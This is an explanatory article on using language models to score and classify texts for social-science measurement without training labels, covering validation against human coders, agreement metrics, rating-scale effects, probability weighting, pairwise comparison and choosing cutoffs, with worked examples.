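# Language models as text annotators without training labels in social science: scores, cutoffs and validity checks

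## Measuring a concept in text, with and without labelled examples

Text annotation, which social scientists also call coding, means assigning a category or a number to each text in a collection so that researchers can count and compare the texts. A political scientist might grade speeches for how populist they are, and a sociologist might mark which newspaper articles report a protest. For decades people did this by hand, or with software built from word lists or hand-labelled examples. Since about 2023, another method has spread that uses no labelled examples. The researcher sends a large language model each text with instructions in ordinary language, and records the number or category it returns.

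The practice is new but already appears in the main journals. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) reviewed 2,143 papers published in eight flagship journals between 2022 and late 2025. They found 27 that prompted a language model to measure a social concept, covering 50 separate measurement tasks. These papers most commonly used the measurements in their primary analysis, so measurement errors can carry over into the published findings.

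### Constructs, codebooks and gold labels

A construct is an abstract concept that a researcher wants to measure, such as populism, fear or politeness. The researcher cannot observe populism in a speech directly, so they have to decide what in the text counts as evidence of it. A codebook records these decisions as definitions and rules for labelling texts.

*PopBERT. Detecting populism and its host ideologies in the German Bundestag* (Erhard, Hanke and colleagues, 2023) uses a common political science definition of populism, in which a virtuous people is set against a corrupt elite. Its codebook splits this into anti-elitism and people-centrism, and coders could mark either one only where the sentence also used moralising language. Five political science students took five and a half months to code 8,795 sentences from the German parliament under these rules. Other researchers grade whole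 speeches. *Populism Meets AI* (Jung, Chatterlev and colleagues, 2025) set out to reproduce one such method with language models. In that method, trained coders read a full speech and grade it from 0 (little or no populism) to 2 (strong populism throughout). They first practise on speeches with settled grades, including one by Tony Blair at 0 and one by Evo Morales at 2.

Two careful codebooks can define the same everyday word differently. In *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith (2025) compared four codebooks for protests. ACLED, a widely used hand-coded dataset on violence and protest, counts only gatherings of three or more people where the protesters are not violent. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, sets no minimum size and includes violent protests. The two codebooks serve different studies and neither is more accurate, so a sentence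 about angry young people smashing shop windows can correctly be labelled a protest under the second but not under the first.

Gold labels are the human labels that a study treats as the reference, and they are usually less certain than the name suggests. Erhard and colleagues' coders often disagreed, above all about what counted as moralising, and could give reasonable grounds on both sides. The team counted a sentence as positive if at least one of the five coders had marked it. A majority rule would have produced fewer positive cases from the same coding, and a different score for any model tested against them.

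### Word lists, fine-tuned classifiers and prompted models

Coding a million sentences by hand is impractical. The oldest alternative is the dictionary, a list of words whose occurrences a program counts in each text. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?*, trace this method back to 1966. It gives the same answer every time, but a simple count treats "good" the same way whether or not "not" comes before it. One speaker in the German parliament said, in translation, "For tenants, this government inaction is really costing them dearly." An existing German dictionary of populist terms scores this sentence zero, although the speaker is blaming an elite on behalf of ordinary people. Erhard and colleagues picked the example by hand, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

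Their own solution was a classifier fine-tuned from a German version of BERT. BERT and its successors RoBERTa and DeBERTa are encoder models. Developers first train such a model on a very large body of text, typically by hiding some of the words and adjusting the model until it can predict them from the words on both sides. Given a new text, the model produces a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning in context, not a reply. The researcher adds a small final layer that turns this list into a probability for each class, then continues training on texts that people have labelled, adjusting the model's internal settings (its weights) until the predictions fit the labels. The classifier never receives the codebook, so in this last stage it learns about populism only from the labelled examples and needs many of them.

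Nearly all current generative models, such as GPT, are decoders. They predict the next token (a word or part of one) from the preceding tokens, add it to the text, and repeat. After further training to follow instructions, such a model will continue a prompt containing a codebook and a speech with text that the researcher can use as a label. Prompting does not change the model's weights. In zero-shot annotation, the prompt contains only the instructions and the text to be labelled, while few-shot annotation adds a handful of labelled examples. Most of the studies in Desai and colleagues' collection were zero-shot. To measure politeness instead of populism, a researcher using a fine-tuned classifier has to label a new set of texts, but one using a prompted model only has to rewrite a few paragraphs of the prompt.

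Halterman and Keith think researchers underrate a risk of this convenience. Human coders who get a vague codebook come back with questions, such as whether labour strikes count as protests, which force the researcher to settle the definition. A language model that receives only the word "protest" will, in their phrase, "fail silently", returning plausible labels based on whatever meaning it learned for the word in training. In simulations, they found that neither a more accurate model nor statistical corrections that combine model labels with human ones fix this kind of error. The corrections fail because the human coders are working from the same incomplete definition. Desai and colleagues found that in 29 of the 50 tasks, researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it, and that the prompts in only 4 tasks spelled out what to include and exclude. However, Halterman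 and Keith had found in earlier work that detailed definitions sometimes lower a model's performance.

### What "label-free" does and does not mean

A label-free method produces scores without labelled training examples, but researchers still need some hand-labelled examples to check whether the scores match the judgement of trained people. Published test results for the model cannot replace these examples. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) argue in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* that such tests usually involve contexts very different from the researcher's own, and they expect researchers to hand-label part of their own collection.

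*The Risks of Using Large Language Models for Text Annotation* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) recommends at least 100 to 200 randomly chosen labelled cases for finding a good prompt and another 100 to 200 for measuring how well it does. The second set matters because when a researcher tries ten prompts and keeps the one with the best score, that score is partly due to luck. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) divides the gold labels into three sets, for drafting prompts, choosing between them and measuring the final performance.

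In a small example from their guide, a model scored how specific a student's study goal was, from 0 to 2. Compared with human labels, it scored seven of ten conversations one point too high and none too low. The model's scores alone would not have shown this bias. In explaining one of the high scores, the model called the goal "specific, measurable, and actionable", but measurability and actionability are separate concepts from specificity. After several rewrites of the prompt, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement explained below, rose from 0.222 to 0.894. Because human labels had shaped the prompt by then, even zero-shot scores may depend partly on labelled data.

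Researchers often fall short of this advice. Desai and colleagues found no reported check for 8 of the 50 tasks, and some checks covered very few texts, in one case 50 posts out of 68,000. If one post in ten expressed the construct, 50 posts would contain about five positive cases, far too few to tell a model that finds half of them from one that finds most.

### A thousand speeches

An invented example helps explain the usual measures of agreement. Of 1,000 speeches, 100 are populist and 900 are not, according to the gold labels. The prevalence of a construct is the share of texts that express it, here 0.10. A model scores each speech from 0 to 10, and the researcher counts those with a score of 7 or more as populist. A cutoff other than 7 would change every number below except the 100 and the 900.

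| | Populist by gold labels | Not populist by gold labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model score 7 or more | 60 (true positives) | 45 (false positives) | 105 |
| Model score below 7 | 40 (misses) | 855 (true negatives) | 895 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of correct labels, here (60 + 855) / 1,000 = 0.915. When a concept is rare, accuracy mostly reflects its rarity. A program that answered "no" to every speech would reach 0.900 without finding any populist speeches.

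Precision is the share of the model's positive labels that are right, 60 / 105 = 0.571, so about 43% of the speeches it labels populist are not. Recall is the share of the truly populist speeches that the model found, 60 / 100 = 0.60. Either measure can be high even when the labelling is poor. Labelling every speech populist gives a recall of 1, and labelling only the most blatant one will probably give a precision of 1.

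Precision also depends on prevalence. Fang and colleagues advise balancing the gold labels across categories, which makes sense when positive cases are scarce. Suppose the researcher checks the model on 100 populist and 100 other speeches. The model still finds 60 of the populist speeches and still wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others, which is now 5 speeches instead of 45. Precision is 60 / 65 = 0.923 in this balanced sample, but only 57 per cent of the model's positive labels are correct in the full collection. Recall is 0.60 in both.

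F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two. It equals twice the true positives divided by the sum of twice the true positives and all errors, which here gives 120 / (120 + 45 + 40) = 0.585. It does not count true negatives, so adding ten thousand obviously non-populist speeches that the model labels correctly would not change it. It gives misses and false alarms equal weight, whether or not they matter equally to the study. As Vickers, Monti and colleagues (2024) point out in *We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP*, F1 also describes only one class. For the class "not populist", the same labels give an F1 of 0.953.

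Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores of all classes, here (0.585 + 0.953) / 2 = 0.769, which largely hides how poorly the model does on the populist speeches. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, warns that some papers use the same name for a different formula, the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. The two formulas agree to three decimals in this example, but they can differ by as much as 0.5. Macro-F1 scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same formula.

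Cohen's kappa corrects accuracy for the agreement expected by chance. The model labels 105 of the 1,000 speeches populist, and the gold labels mark 100. If the two sets of labels were unrelated, they would still agree on "populist" for 0.105 × 0.100 = 0.0105 of the speeches and on "not populist" for 0.895 × 0.900 = 0.8055, a total of 0.816. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (0.915 − 0.816) / (1 − 0.816) = 0.538. The program that always answers "no" scores 0. But kappa does not show whether the model's errors are mostly misses or mostly false alarms, which determines whether a study understates or overstates how much populism there is.

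Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of coders, allows for missing labels, and can take account of how far apart two grades are. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. By a common convention, 0.8 or more supports firm conclusions and values from 0.667 to 0.8 support only tentative ones. Like kappa, it can be very low when nearly all texts fall in one category, so readers need the raw agreement as well. Jung and colleagues report an alpha of 0 between the human graders of British speeches, where almost every grade was 0. For 91.6 per cent of sentences in Erhard and colleagues' data, coders agreed on whether a right-wing ideology was present, but Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two coders, was 0.364.

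### Scores on a scale

A researcher who keeps the model's scores as numbers, without a cutoff, needs other measures. Rank correlation (usually Spearman's) measures how closely the order of the texts by model score matches their order by human grade, and a value of 1 means the two orders are the same. Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared difference between the model's scores and the human grades. It gives a typical error in the units of the scale and counts large errors more heavily. If a model scored every speech exactly two points above the human grade, its rank correlation would be 1 and its RMSE would be 2.

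Rank correlation and root mean squared error (RMSE) can favour different models. Jung and colleagues had several models grade twelve speeches for populism on a scale from 0 to 2, and ran OpenAI's GPT-5 both with extended reasoning and with almost none. Minimal reasoning gave a higher rank correlation with the human grades (0.847 against 0.794), but extended reasoning gave a smaller RMSE (0.233 against 0.320). Small differences in rank correlation mean little with so few speeches, several of them tied near zero. Still, rank correlation is the more relevant measure for ordering speakers from less to more populist, and RMSE for estimating how populist a speech is.

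A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures the intended concept. Meta's smaller Llama 4 model, Scout, graded the same twelve speeches five times, and the five runs had an alpha of 0.872, comfortably reliable by the usual convention. When Jung and colleagues added the human grades as a sixth rater, alpha fell to 0.646. Even this figure overstates the model's agreement with the human grades, because five of the six raters are its own runs. Its rank correlation with the human grades was only 0.374, a weakness that repeated runs alone would not have revealed.

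Agreement with human coders is better evidence, but *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) treats it as necessary but not sufficient for validity. If most of the populist speeches in a collection came from opposition parties, a model that detected oppositional tone instead of populism could match the human labels well and still misclassify speeches from the first populist government. Researchers therefore have several further tests of construct validity.

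## How a model turns a text into a score

The simplest way to get a score from a language model is to ask it for a number on a fixed scale. Researchers can also use the probabilities the model gave to the other numbers, or ask it an easier question, such as which of two speeches is more populist.

### Asking for a rating

OpenAI's *GABRIEL* is a free Python package that collects ratings in this direct way. The researcher supplies a spreadsheet of texts and a description of each attribute, such as "How populist is the rhetoric in this speech?" The package puts each text and the descriptions into a standard prompt, sends it to an OpenAI model, and records ratings from 0 to 100. GABRIEL has no model of its own and does no training. *GPT as a measurement tool* (Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer, 2026) compares it to the statistics program Stata, which runs calculations that researchers could program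 themselves.

In one of their examples, a passage in which Harry Truman says the Kremlin's rulers fear the free world's ideas scored 91 for foreign policy, 45 for populism and 2 for optimism about technology. They estimate that rating 240 State of the Union speeches on ten attributes costs $3.46 with GPT-5 and about $2,600 with human coders paid $15 an hour. They also report that the ratings are about as good as human ones.

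A one-line description does not define the difference between a 45 and a 55, and a model's scores depend partly on the scale. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five recent models rate 11,700 texts for political leaning, sentiment or toxicity on each of 16 scales, including 1 to 5, −2 to +2 and 0 to 20. They then converted all the scores to a common range from 0 to 1. Changing one feature of the scale moved a text's score by about 0.10 on average and put about a fifth of the texts in a different third of the range.

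Toxicity was the least stable, with 29 to 40 per cent of comments changing category. On scales with negative numbers, the models appeared to treat 0 as "not toxic" although it was the midpoint, so many more comments scored in the top third. Adding a detailed scoring rubric to the prompt made almost no difference. Agreement with human raters also varies with the scale. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found the highest agreement on a scale from 0 to 5.

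### Heaping

A model rating texts from 0 to 100 rarely uses all 101 points. It returns a few numbers much more often than the rest, which statisticians call heaping. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) had Meta's Llama 3.3 rate campaign advertisements from 1 to 9, and it answered 1 or 8 for most of them. On scales from 0 to 100, the most common ratings are usually multiples of 5 or 10. *One Size Fits None* (2026) asked models for investment advice, and 89 to 100 per cent of the percentages they gave without web search were multiples of 5. Only 7 of the 25 ratings in Asirvatham and colleagues' table of examples are multiples of 5, close to what chance would give, but 25 ratings are too few to show that GABRIEL avoids heaping.

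Models' scores cluster on certain numbers partly because of the text the models learn from. In Dolma, a large public collection of training text, Licht and colleagues found the phrase "25 percent" about 5 million times, against about 1 million for "24 percent" or "26 percent". A model that has learned to predict the next token will be more likely to output numbers that people often write. Developers also rarely reward a model for spreading its answers across a range.

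Models differ in which numbers they return most often. In the random-number tests in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026), Qwen and Mistral models tended to return 1, while a Llama model tended to return the highest numbers. Adding a description of the scoring task to the prompt changed these tendencies. A researcher therefore can't measure a model's bias once and apply the same correction in every later study.

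Heaping hides differences between texts. If a model gives a 6 to both a mildly populist speech and a moderately populist one, no later analysis of the ratings can distinguish them.

### Weighting the answers by their probability

The model may still have distinguished the two speeches before it wrote the 6. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a plain rating keeps only the token it returns. A weighted score uses the probabilities of all the numbers on the scale. For a scale from 1 to 9, the formula is:

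score = [1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 9 × P(9)] / [P(1) + P(2) + … + P(9)]

P(6) is the probability that the model's answer is the token "6". The division corrects for any probability that went to tokens outside the scale, such as the first word of a sentence. In this invented example, 0.10 went to such tokens for each speech:

| | P(4) | P(5) | P(6) | P(7) | P(8) | Most probable answer | Weighted score |
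|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech A | 0 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 | 5.70 / 0.90 = 6.33 |
| Speech B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0 | 6 | 4.95 / 0.90 = 5.50 |

A plain rating would be 6 for both speeches, while the weighted scores put A well above B.

Weighting the scores by probability separates texts much less when the model is very confident. Suppose the model gives 6 a probability of 0.99 for both speeches, with the last 0.01 on 7 for speech A and on 5 for speech B. The weighted scores are 6.01 and 5.99, so speech A still ranks higher, but only by 0.02.

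Licht and colleagues had two Llama models rate survey answers about immigration, and both gave 6 most often. The larger model was much more confident in its answers, so weighting smoothed its scores less.

The training that turns a model into a chat assistant tends to make it overconfident. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on a test of general knowledge. The average gap between the model's stated probabilities and its actual success rate rose from 0.007 before this training to 0.074 after it. Newer models differ in how often they give extreme probabilities. When Denney and DiGiuseppe had them judge which of two political parties was further to the right, 74 per cent of the probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna were below 0.01 or above 0.99, compared with 16 per cent for Qwen3.8-27B, a model whose weights anyone can download.

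With many commercial models, researchers cannot get all the probabilities. When Licht and colleagues tried probability weighting with OpenAI's GPT-4o, the interface returned only the 20 most probable tokens. For more than 90 per cent of texts, at least one number on the scale was missing from that list. A missing number has a low probability, so leaving it out usually has little effect on the average. But the interfaces have since become more restrictive. Denney and DiGiuseppe report that OpenAI returns at most five tokens for GPT-6 Luna, and none when the model reasons before answering, while Anthropic returns no probabilities at all.

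A likely reason is that full probabilities would help a competitor train a copy of the model. Probabilities from a reasoning model would also be less useful for weighting. The reasoning has often settled the answer before the model writes its number, so nearly all the probability falls on one token.

A few products offer the probabilities directly. JEV, which the company TypeSafe released in September 2026, returns a probability for each answer the researcher supplies instead of writing text. It can also return the weighted average for a scale of up to ten worded levels. Denney and DiGiuseppe found that JEV did about as well as GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-27B across seven published studies. TypeSafe has not published how JEV works.

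### Comparing texts in pairs

Human coders often find it easier to say which of two texts is more fearful than to rate either one from 1 to 9, so political scientists were collecting such comparisons before language models could make them. They commonly turn the comparisons into scores with a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

The Bradley-Terry model gives each text a positive number called its strength. If text A has strength a and text B has strength b, then:

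P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

Suppose 30 coders compare each pair of three speeches, A, B and C. A beats B in 20 of the 30 judgements, B beats C in 20, and A beats C in 24. Strengths of 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C fit these results exactly, because 4 / (4 + 2) is 20 / 30, 2 / (2 + 1) is 20 / 30, and 4 / (4 + 1) is 24 / 30. Real comparisons rarely fit exactly, so software finds the strengths that make the observed results most probable.

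Researchers usually report the natural logarithms of the strengths, here 1.39, 0.69 and 0. Speech B sits halfway between the other two. In terms of these scores, which Licht and colleagues call z, the same formula reads:

P(A beats B) = e^z(A) / (e^z(A) + e^z(B))

The distances between the scores come from the split votes. If all 30 coders had put A above both other speeches, no finite strength for A would fit the results perfectly, and the researcher would have to add a penalty to keep the estimate finite. The scores also have no natural zero. Strengths of 400, 200 and 100 give the same probabilities as 4, 2 and 1, and three mild speeches could produce the same results as three fiery ones. GABRIEL's ranking function, which also uses pairwise comparisons, reports how many standard deviations each text lies above or below the average for its collection. A score of 1.5 means that a text is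 high relative to its collection, even if every text in the collection is mild.

When a language model replaces the coders, the researcher can use its probability for each answer instead of a count of votes. *Who can we trust?* (2026) calls this approach soft Bradley-Terry. The order of the texts in the prompt can change that probability, so Licht and colleagues presented every pair in four layouts, swapping the order of the texts, the labels "Text 1" and "Text 2", or both. For one pair, the probability that the first text was higher on the construct was 0.996 in the first layout, 0.301 in another, and 0.688 on average over all four. With only the first layout, the researcher would have recorded near certainty about a fairly close comparison.

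Pairwise scoring also requires many requests to the model. A collection of 1,000 texts contains 499,500 possible pairs. Researchers avoid most of them by comparing each text with a random sample of others, but Denney and DiGiuseppe estimate that this still takes about 20 times as many requests as rating each text once. One of the studies they repeated used 28,040 comparisons to scale 1,402 survey answers.

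### Averaging over sentences, prompts and runs

For long documents, researchers can score small pieces and average them. In 2025, Gaël Le Mens and Aina Gallego published a method of this kind, which they call asking and averaging. The model rates each sentence, or answers "NA" if the sentence has no relevant political content, and the document's score is the mean of the numeric ratings. *How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (2026) applies the same idea to parties' environmental positions in the 2024 European elections.

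How the method treats irrelevant sentences can matter more than the ratings. In a ten-sentence speech, for example, four sentences might be strongly populist and score 8, 8, 7 and 9, while the other six thank the audience and organisers. If the model marks those six "NA", the speech averages 8. If it rates each of them 1, the speech averages 3.8. The first number measures how populist the speaker is when talking politics, and the second measures how populist the speech is as a whole. The researcher has to decide which one fits the construct.

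Denney and DiGiuseppe repeated Le Mens and Gallego's test on 18 British party manifestos, which contain 18,263 sentences. GPT-6 Luna's averaged scores correlated with expert placements at 0.977 on economic policy and 0.952 on social policy. A manifesto has about a thousand sentences on average, so many errors on single sentences cancel out. Errors don't cancel out this way when a researcher scores individual tweets, and high correlations for manifestos are weak evidence of how well the model rates a single sentence.

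Averaging scores over differently worded prompts reduces the influence of any one wording, and averaging over repeated runs reduces random variation. GABRIEL has a setting for the number of runs. If an interface doesn't return probabilities, repeated runs can also be used to estimate them, as long as the model samples its answers with some randomness. If the model gives 6 a probability of 0.45, about 45 per cent of runs will return a 6, so the average of many runs approaches the weighted score. When the model puts nearly all its probability on one score, this works no better than weighting. If 6 has a probability of 0.99, for example, ten runs will all return 6 about nine times in ten. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that the runs have in common.

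### Three political-science datasets

Licht and colleagues ran the fullest comparison of these methods, on texts from two published political science studies. In one dataset, coders compared 334 answers to an open survey question about immigration by how much fear, anxiety or worry they expressed. In another, coders compared transcripts of 935 television advertisements from the 2008 United States Senate elections by how negative they were about a candidate. The largest dataset contains 3,499 short statements by members of the House of Representatives in committee hearings, and coders judged which statement was closer to grandstanding, meaning that the speaker was taking positions or attacking someone instead of seeking information.

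Trained online workers had compared 6,489 pairs of survey answers, 9,489 pairs of advertisements and 38,348 pairs of statements. Licht and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the human comparisons in each dataset and used the resulting scores as the reference. They tested the methods on 100 texts from each dataset, measuring rank correlation with the reference and RMSE on a scale from 0 to 1.

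The researchers used two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable weights), and three Qwen 2.5 models, with 7, 32 and 72 billion. The models gave direct ratings on a scale from 1 to 9, because some models split a number like 10 into two tokens, which would complicate the weighting. Each model also judged the pairs that the human coders had seen. They ran both methods with instructions alone and with five labelled examples in the prompt.

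They also fine-tuned smaller models on the human comparisons. The model learns to give each text a number, and training pushes the number for the text that coders chose above the number for the other. After training it scores one text at a time and needs no more comparisons. The table shows results for the largest Qwen model and for DeBERTa-v3-large, an encoder of the BERT family, with rank correlation first and RMSE second:

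| Method | Immigration fear | Ad negativity | Grandstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 72B, pairs, five examples | 0.84 / 0.16 | 0.87 / 0.19 | 0.56 / 0.19 |
| Qwen 72B, weighted rating, no examples | 0.81 / 0.23 | 0.91 / 0.13 | 0.60 / 0.21 |
| Qwen 72B, weighted rating, five examples | 0.87 / 0.20 | 0.92 / 0.17 | 0.66 / 0.29 |
| DeBERTa, 500 labelled pairs | 0.79 / 0.28 | 0.86 / 0.23 | 0.67 / 0.22 |
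| DeBERTa, 2,000 labelled pairs | 0.89 / 0.19 | 0.89 / 0.19 | 0.73 / 0.22 |
| DeBERTa, all training pairs | 0.91 / 0.18 | 0.91 / 0.19 | 0.78 / 0.16 |

With five examples, Qwen's weighted ratings ordered the texts better than its pairwise comparisons did in all three datasets, and at much lower cost. Human coders usually do better with pairwise comparisons. The weighting matters, because Licht and colleagues found that plain ratings did worse than pairwise comparisons.

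Pairwise scoring, however, had lower RMSE for immigration fear and grandstanding, possibly because the reference scores also came from a Bradley-Terry model, so the pairwise scores may match the shape of their distribution more easily. Adding five examples to the weighted rating also improved Qwen's ordering of the advertisements and statements but raised its RMSE.

Rank correlation alone can make two models look interchangeable when their errors differ widely. On the advertisements, with no examples, Llama 3.3 and the largest Qwen model had rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.91 but RMSEs of 0.29 and 0.13. Llama was so confident that its scores stayed bunched near 0, 0.9 and 1 even after weighting.

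How fine-tuning compared with prompting depended on the task and the number of labelled pairs. For grandstanding, DeBERTa ordered the texts as well as the best prompted model after training on 500 pairs, and did clearly better with more. For immigration fear, it needed between 1,000 and 2,000 pairs to match the best prompted rank correlation of 0.87. For the advertisements, it never beat the best prompted model, even with all 6,760 training pairs. A research team can judge 500 pairs of short texts with modest effort, but the result depends on how the team uses the labels. When Licht and colleagues trained DeBERTa to predict the reference scores directly, it needed more data and its RMSE was unstable.

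The human reference also contains errors. For the advertisements, experts' direct ratings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the reference, lower than Qwen's 0.91. Licht and colleagues also picked 60 pairs of survey answers that the reference and Qwen had ranked in opposite orders, and asked four people to judge them without knowing which ranking came from where. The majority agreed with Qwen on 41 pairs and with the reference on one, and gave no usable verdict on the rest. Two of the four judges had co-written the paper, and the judges often disagreed, but the result suggests that some of the measured error was in the human scores.

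Newer models have since replaced all of these. Denney and DiGiuseppe's study comes closest to a repeat with 2026 models, and it found little improvement on tasks that GPT-4o already handled well. On 243 pairs of survey answers that experts had also judged, GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.828, GPT-6 Luna 0.817 and Qwen3.8-27B 0.782. On the British manifestos, the new models' correlations were within about 0.01 of GPT-4o's. The study's main comparisons are between models, not scoring methods, so the finding that weighted ratings match or beat pairwise prompting still rests on the 2025 study. Weighting has also become harder to use with commercial models because their interfaces return fewer probabilities.

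### Order, distance and level

Which method is good enough depends on how the researcher will use the scores. Some uses need only the order of the texts, such as picking out the 200 most fearful survey answers for close reading or testing whether older respondents tend to rank higher than younger ones. For these uses, heaping does limited harm, mainly by creating ties, and both pairwise scores and confident weighted scores can work well.

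Comparing group averages, tracking change over time and using the score in a regression also depend on the distances between scores. Suppose human coders score one party's two speeches 4 and 5 for populism and another party's 6 and 7, so the parties' averages are 2 points apart. A model that scores the way Llama does might give the first pair 1 and 1 and the second 8 and 8. It never ranks a less populist speech above a more populist one, but it widens the gap between the parties to 7 points.

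Other questions concern the level, such as whether a parliament's speeches are populist at all, or whether one country's press is more fearful than another's that was scored in a separate study. Pairwise scores alone cannot answer these questions because they are relative to the texts being compared. Direct ratings give each text a level, but Jo and colleagues' results show that part of that level comes from the rating scale.

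A model can be better at comparing parties than at judging how much emphasis one party puts on an issue. Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, asked seven models about eight parties in Japan and South Korea and checked the answers against the Manifesto Project's hand-coded manifestos. The models correctly identified which of four parties put most emphasis on an issue 58.1 per cent of the time, against 22.2 per cent for always naming the same party. When they placed one party on a four-level scale of emphasis, they were right 22.4 per cent of the time, against 37.9 per cent for always giving the same level.

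The models answered from memory, without seeing a manifesto, so the experiment doesn't measure how well they read. When the researchers put the correct levels in the prompt, accuracy rose to 95.6 per cent, which shows that the models could use the scale once they had the facts. Researchers who supply the full text should expect smaller errors of level, but the model may still give a 7 to a text that their coders would score differently. This matters most when researchers convert scores into yes-or-no labels, because a cutoff depends on where each score falls on the scale.

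## Choosing the cutoff that turns scores into classes

A cutoff is the score at or above which a text counts as a case of the construct. Researchers often apply one to graded scores for practical reasons. Most gold labels are yes or no, so calculating precision, recall and F1 requires yes-or-no labels from the model too. Some research questions require a count, such as how many speeches in a parliament are populist. Fine-tuned classifiers usually return a class, so researchers who compare one with a prompted model have to put both outputs into the same form.

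Turning scores into classes discards information. A cutoff of 7 puts speeches scored 7 and 10 in the same class but speeches scored 6 and 7 in different ones. Jo and colleagues give the example of toxicity scores from 0 to 1 cut into equal thirds, where a comment that moves from 0.30 to 0.36 changes category but one that moves from 0.70 to 0.95 does not. Because models' scores cluster on a few numbers, moving a cutoff by one point may reclassify hundreds of texts or none.

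### The thousand speeches at three cutoffs

The earlier example had 100 populist speeches and 900 others, with a cutoff of 7. The full distribution of the model's scores is:

| Model score | Populist speeches | Other speeches | Share that are populist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 10 | 620 | 1.6% |
| 3–4 | 10 | 190 | 5% |
| 5–6 | 20 | 45 | 31% |
| 7–8 | 35 | 35 | 50% |
| 9–10 | 25 | 10 | 71% |

Three possible cutoffs give these results:

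| Cutoff | Speeches labelled populist | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 170 (17%) | 0.471 | 0.80 | 0.593 | 0.534 |
| 7 | 105 (10.5%) | 0.571 | 0.60 | 0.585 | 0.538 |
| 9 | 35 (3.5%) | 0.714 | 0.25 | 0.370 | 0.336 |

F1 is highest at a cutoff of 5 and kappa at 7, both by tiny margins. Accuracy is 0.915 at both 7 and 9, although the model finds 60 populist speeches at 7 and 25 at 9. The best cutoff therefore depends on the measure, and cutoffs with nearly the same F1 can give very different numbers of populist speeches.

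The gold labels often depend on a cutoff as well. Erhard and colleagues, for example, counted a sentence as populist if one coder in five said it was. In *Towards Cost-Efficient Video Dataset Construction with Large Language Models*, Mohammed, Adams and colleagues (2026) asked four people to judge from titles and descriptions whether online videos suited a dataset about emotions, and counted a video as relevant if at least three said it did. The judges split two against two on 167 videos, and counting those as relevant would have roughly doubled the number of relevant videos.

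Changing the cutoff for the human grades can change the best cutoff for the model's scores. Suppose the coders had graded the thousand speeches from 0 to 2, and the researcher first counted a grade of 1 or more as populist. If the researcher then required 1.5 or more, perhaps only 40 speeches would count as populist, with 2, 3, 5, 12 and 18 of them in the five score bands. F1 would then be 0.333 at a cutoff of 5, 0.414 at 7 and 0.480 at 9, so the best cutoff would move from 5 to 9 with the same model scores.

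Small shifts in the cutoff may matter much less. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a detector of false statements in generated text. Its developers cut both the reference labels and the detector's scores at 0.5, then moved each cutoff in turn to 0.45 and 0.55. The detector's performance changed by at most 1.66 percentage points on four mathematics and science benchmarks, and by 3.37 on a financial one. But researchers cannot make shifts that small on a coarse scale such as 0 to 2.

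### Six rules

Researchers set cutoffs in several ways, some of which need gold labels:

| Rule | How it works | Needs gold labels? | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | Cut at the middle of the scale, or at 0.5 for a probability | No | 5 |
| Fixed in advance | Cut where a theory or the prompt's own definitions put the boundary | No | 7, if the prompt describes 7 as "clearly populist" |
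| Median split | Label the higher-scoring half of the texts | No | 1 or 2 |
| F1-maximising | Try every cutoff on a labelled sample and keep the one with the highest F1 | Yes | 5 |
| One per construct | Fit a separate cutoff for each concept | Yes, for each concept | 5 for populism, perhaps 8 for politeness |
| Prevalence-matched | Choose the cutoff that labels as many texts as the human coders did | Yes, or an outside estimate of prevalence | 7 |

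### Cutoffs set without labels

The midpoint rule assumes that coders would separate the classes at the middle of the model's scale. *SESR-Eval* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2025) tested a similar assumption on 24 systematic reviews in software engineering, whose authors had screened thousands of papers by title and abstract. Nine models rated each paper's relevance from 1 to 7, and the study calculated precision, recall and F1 at every cutoff. Average F1 across the reviews was highest near the middle of the scale.

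In five of the reviews, however, F1 fell as the cutoff rose. The original reviewers had included more than half of the papers in each of these reviews, compared with 12 per cent in the whole dataset. When most texts are positive, labelling nearly all of them positive gives a high F1.

A model asked for a yes or no still applies a cutoff, but one that the researcher can't see or adjust. Matveyenko, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant*, compared ratings with yes-or-no answers while building Muse, a tool that labels passages of interviews and other documents with researchers' codes. With the same prompt settings, GPT-4o's ratings from 1 to 10 reached a kappa of 0.545 with human coders, against 0.513 for its yes-or-no answers. The team used the human labels to pick the best cutoff for each code, so some of this small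 advantage comes from those labels.

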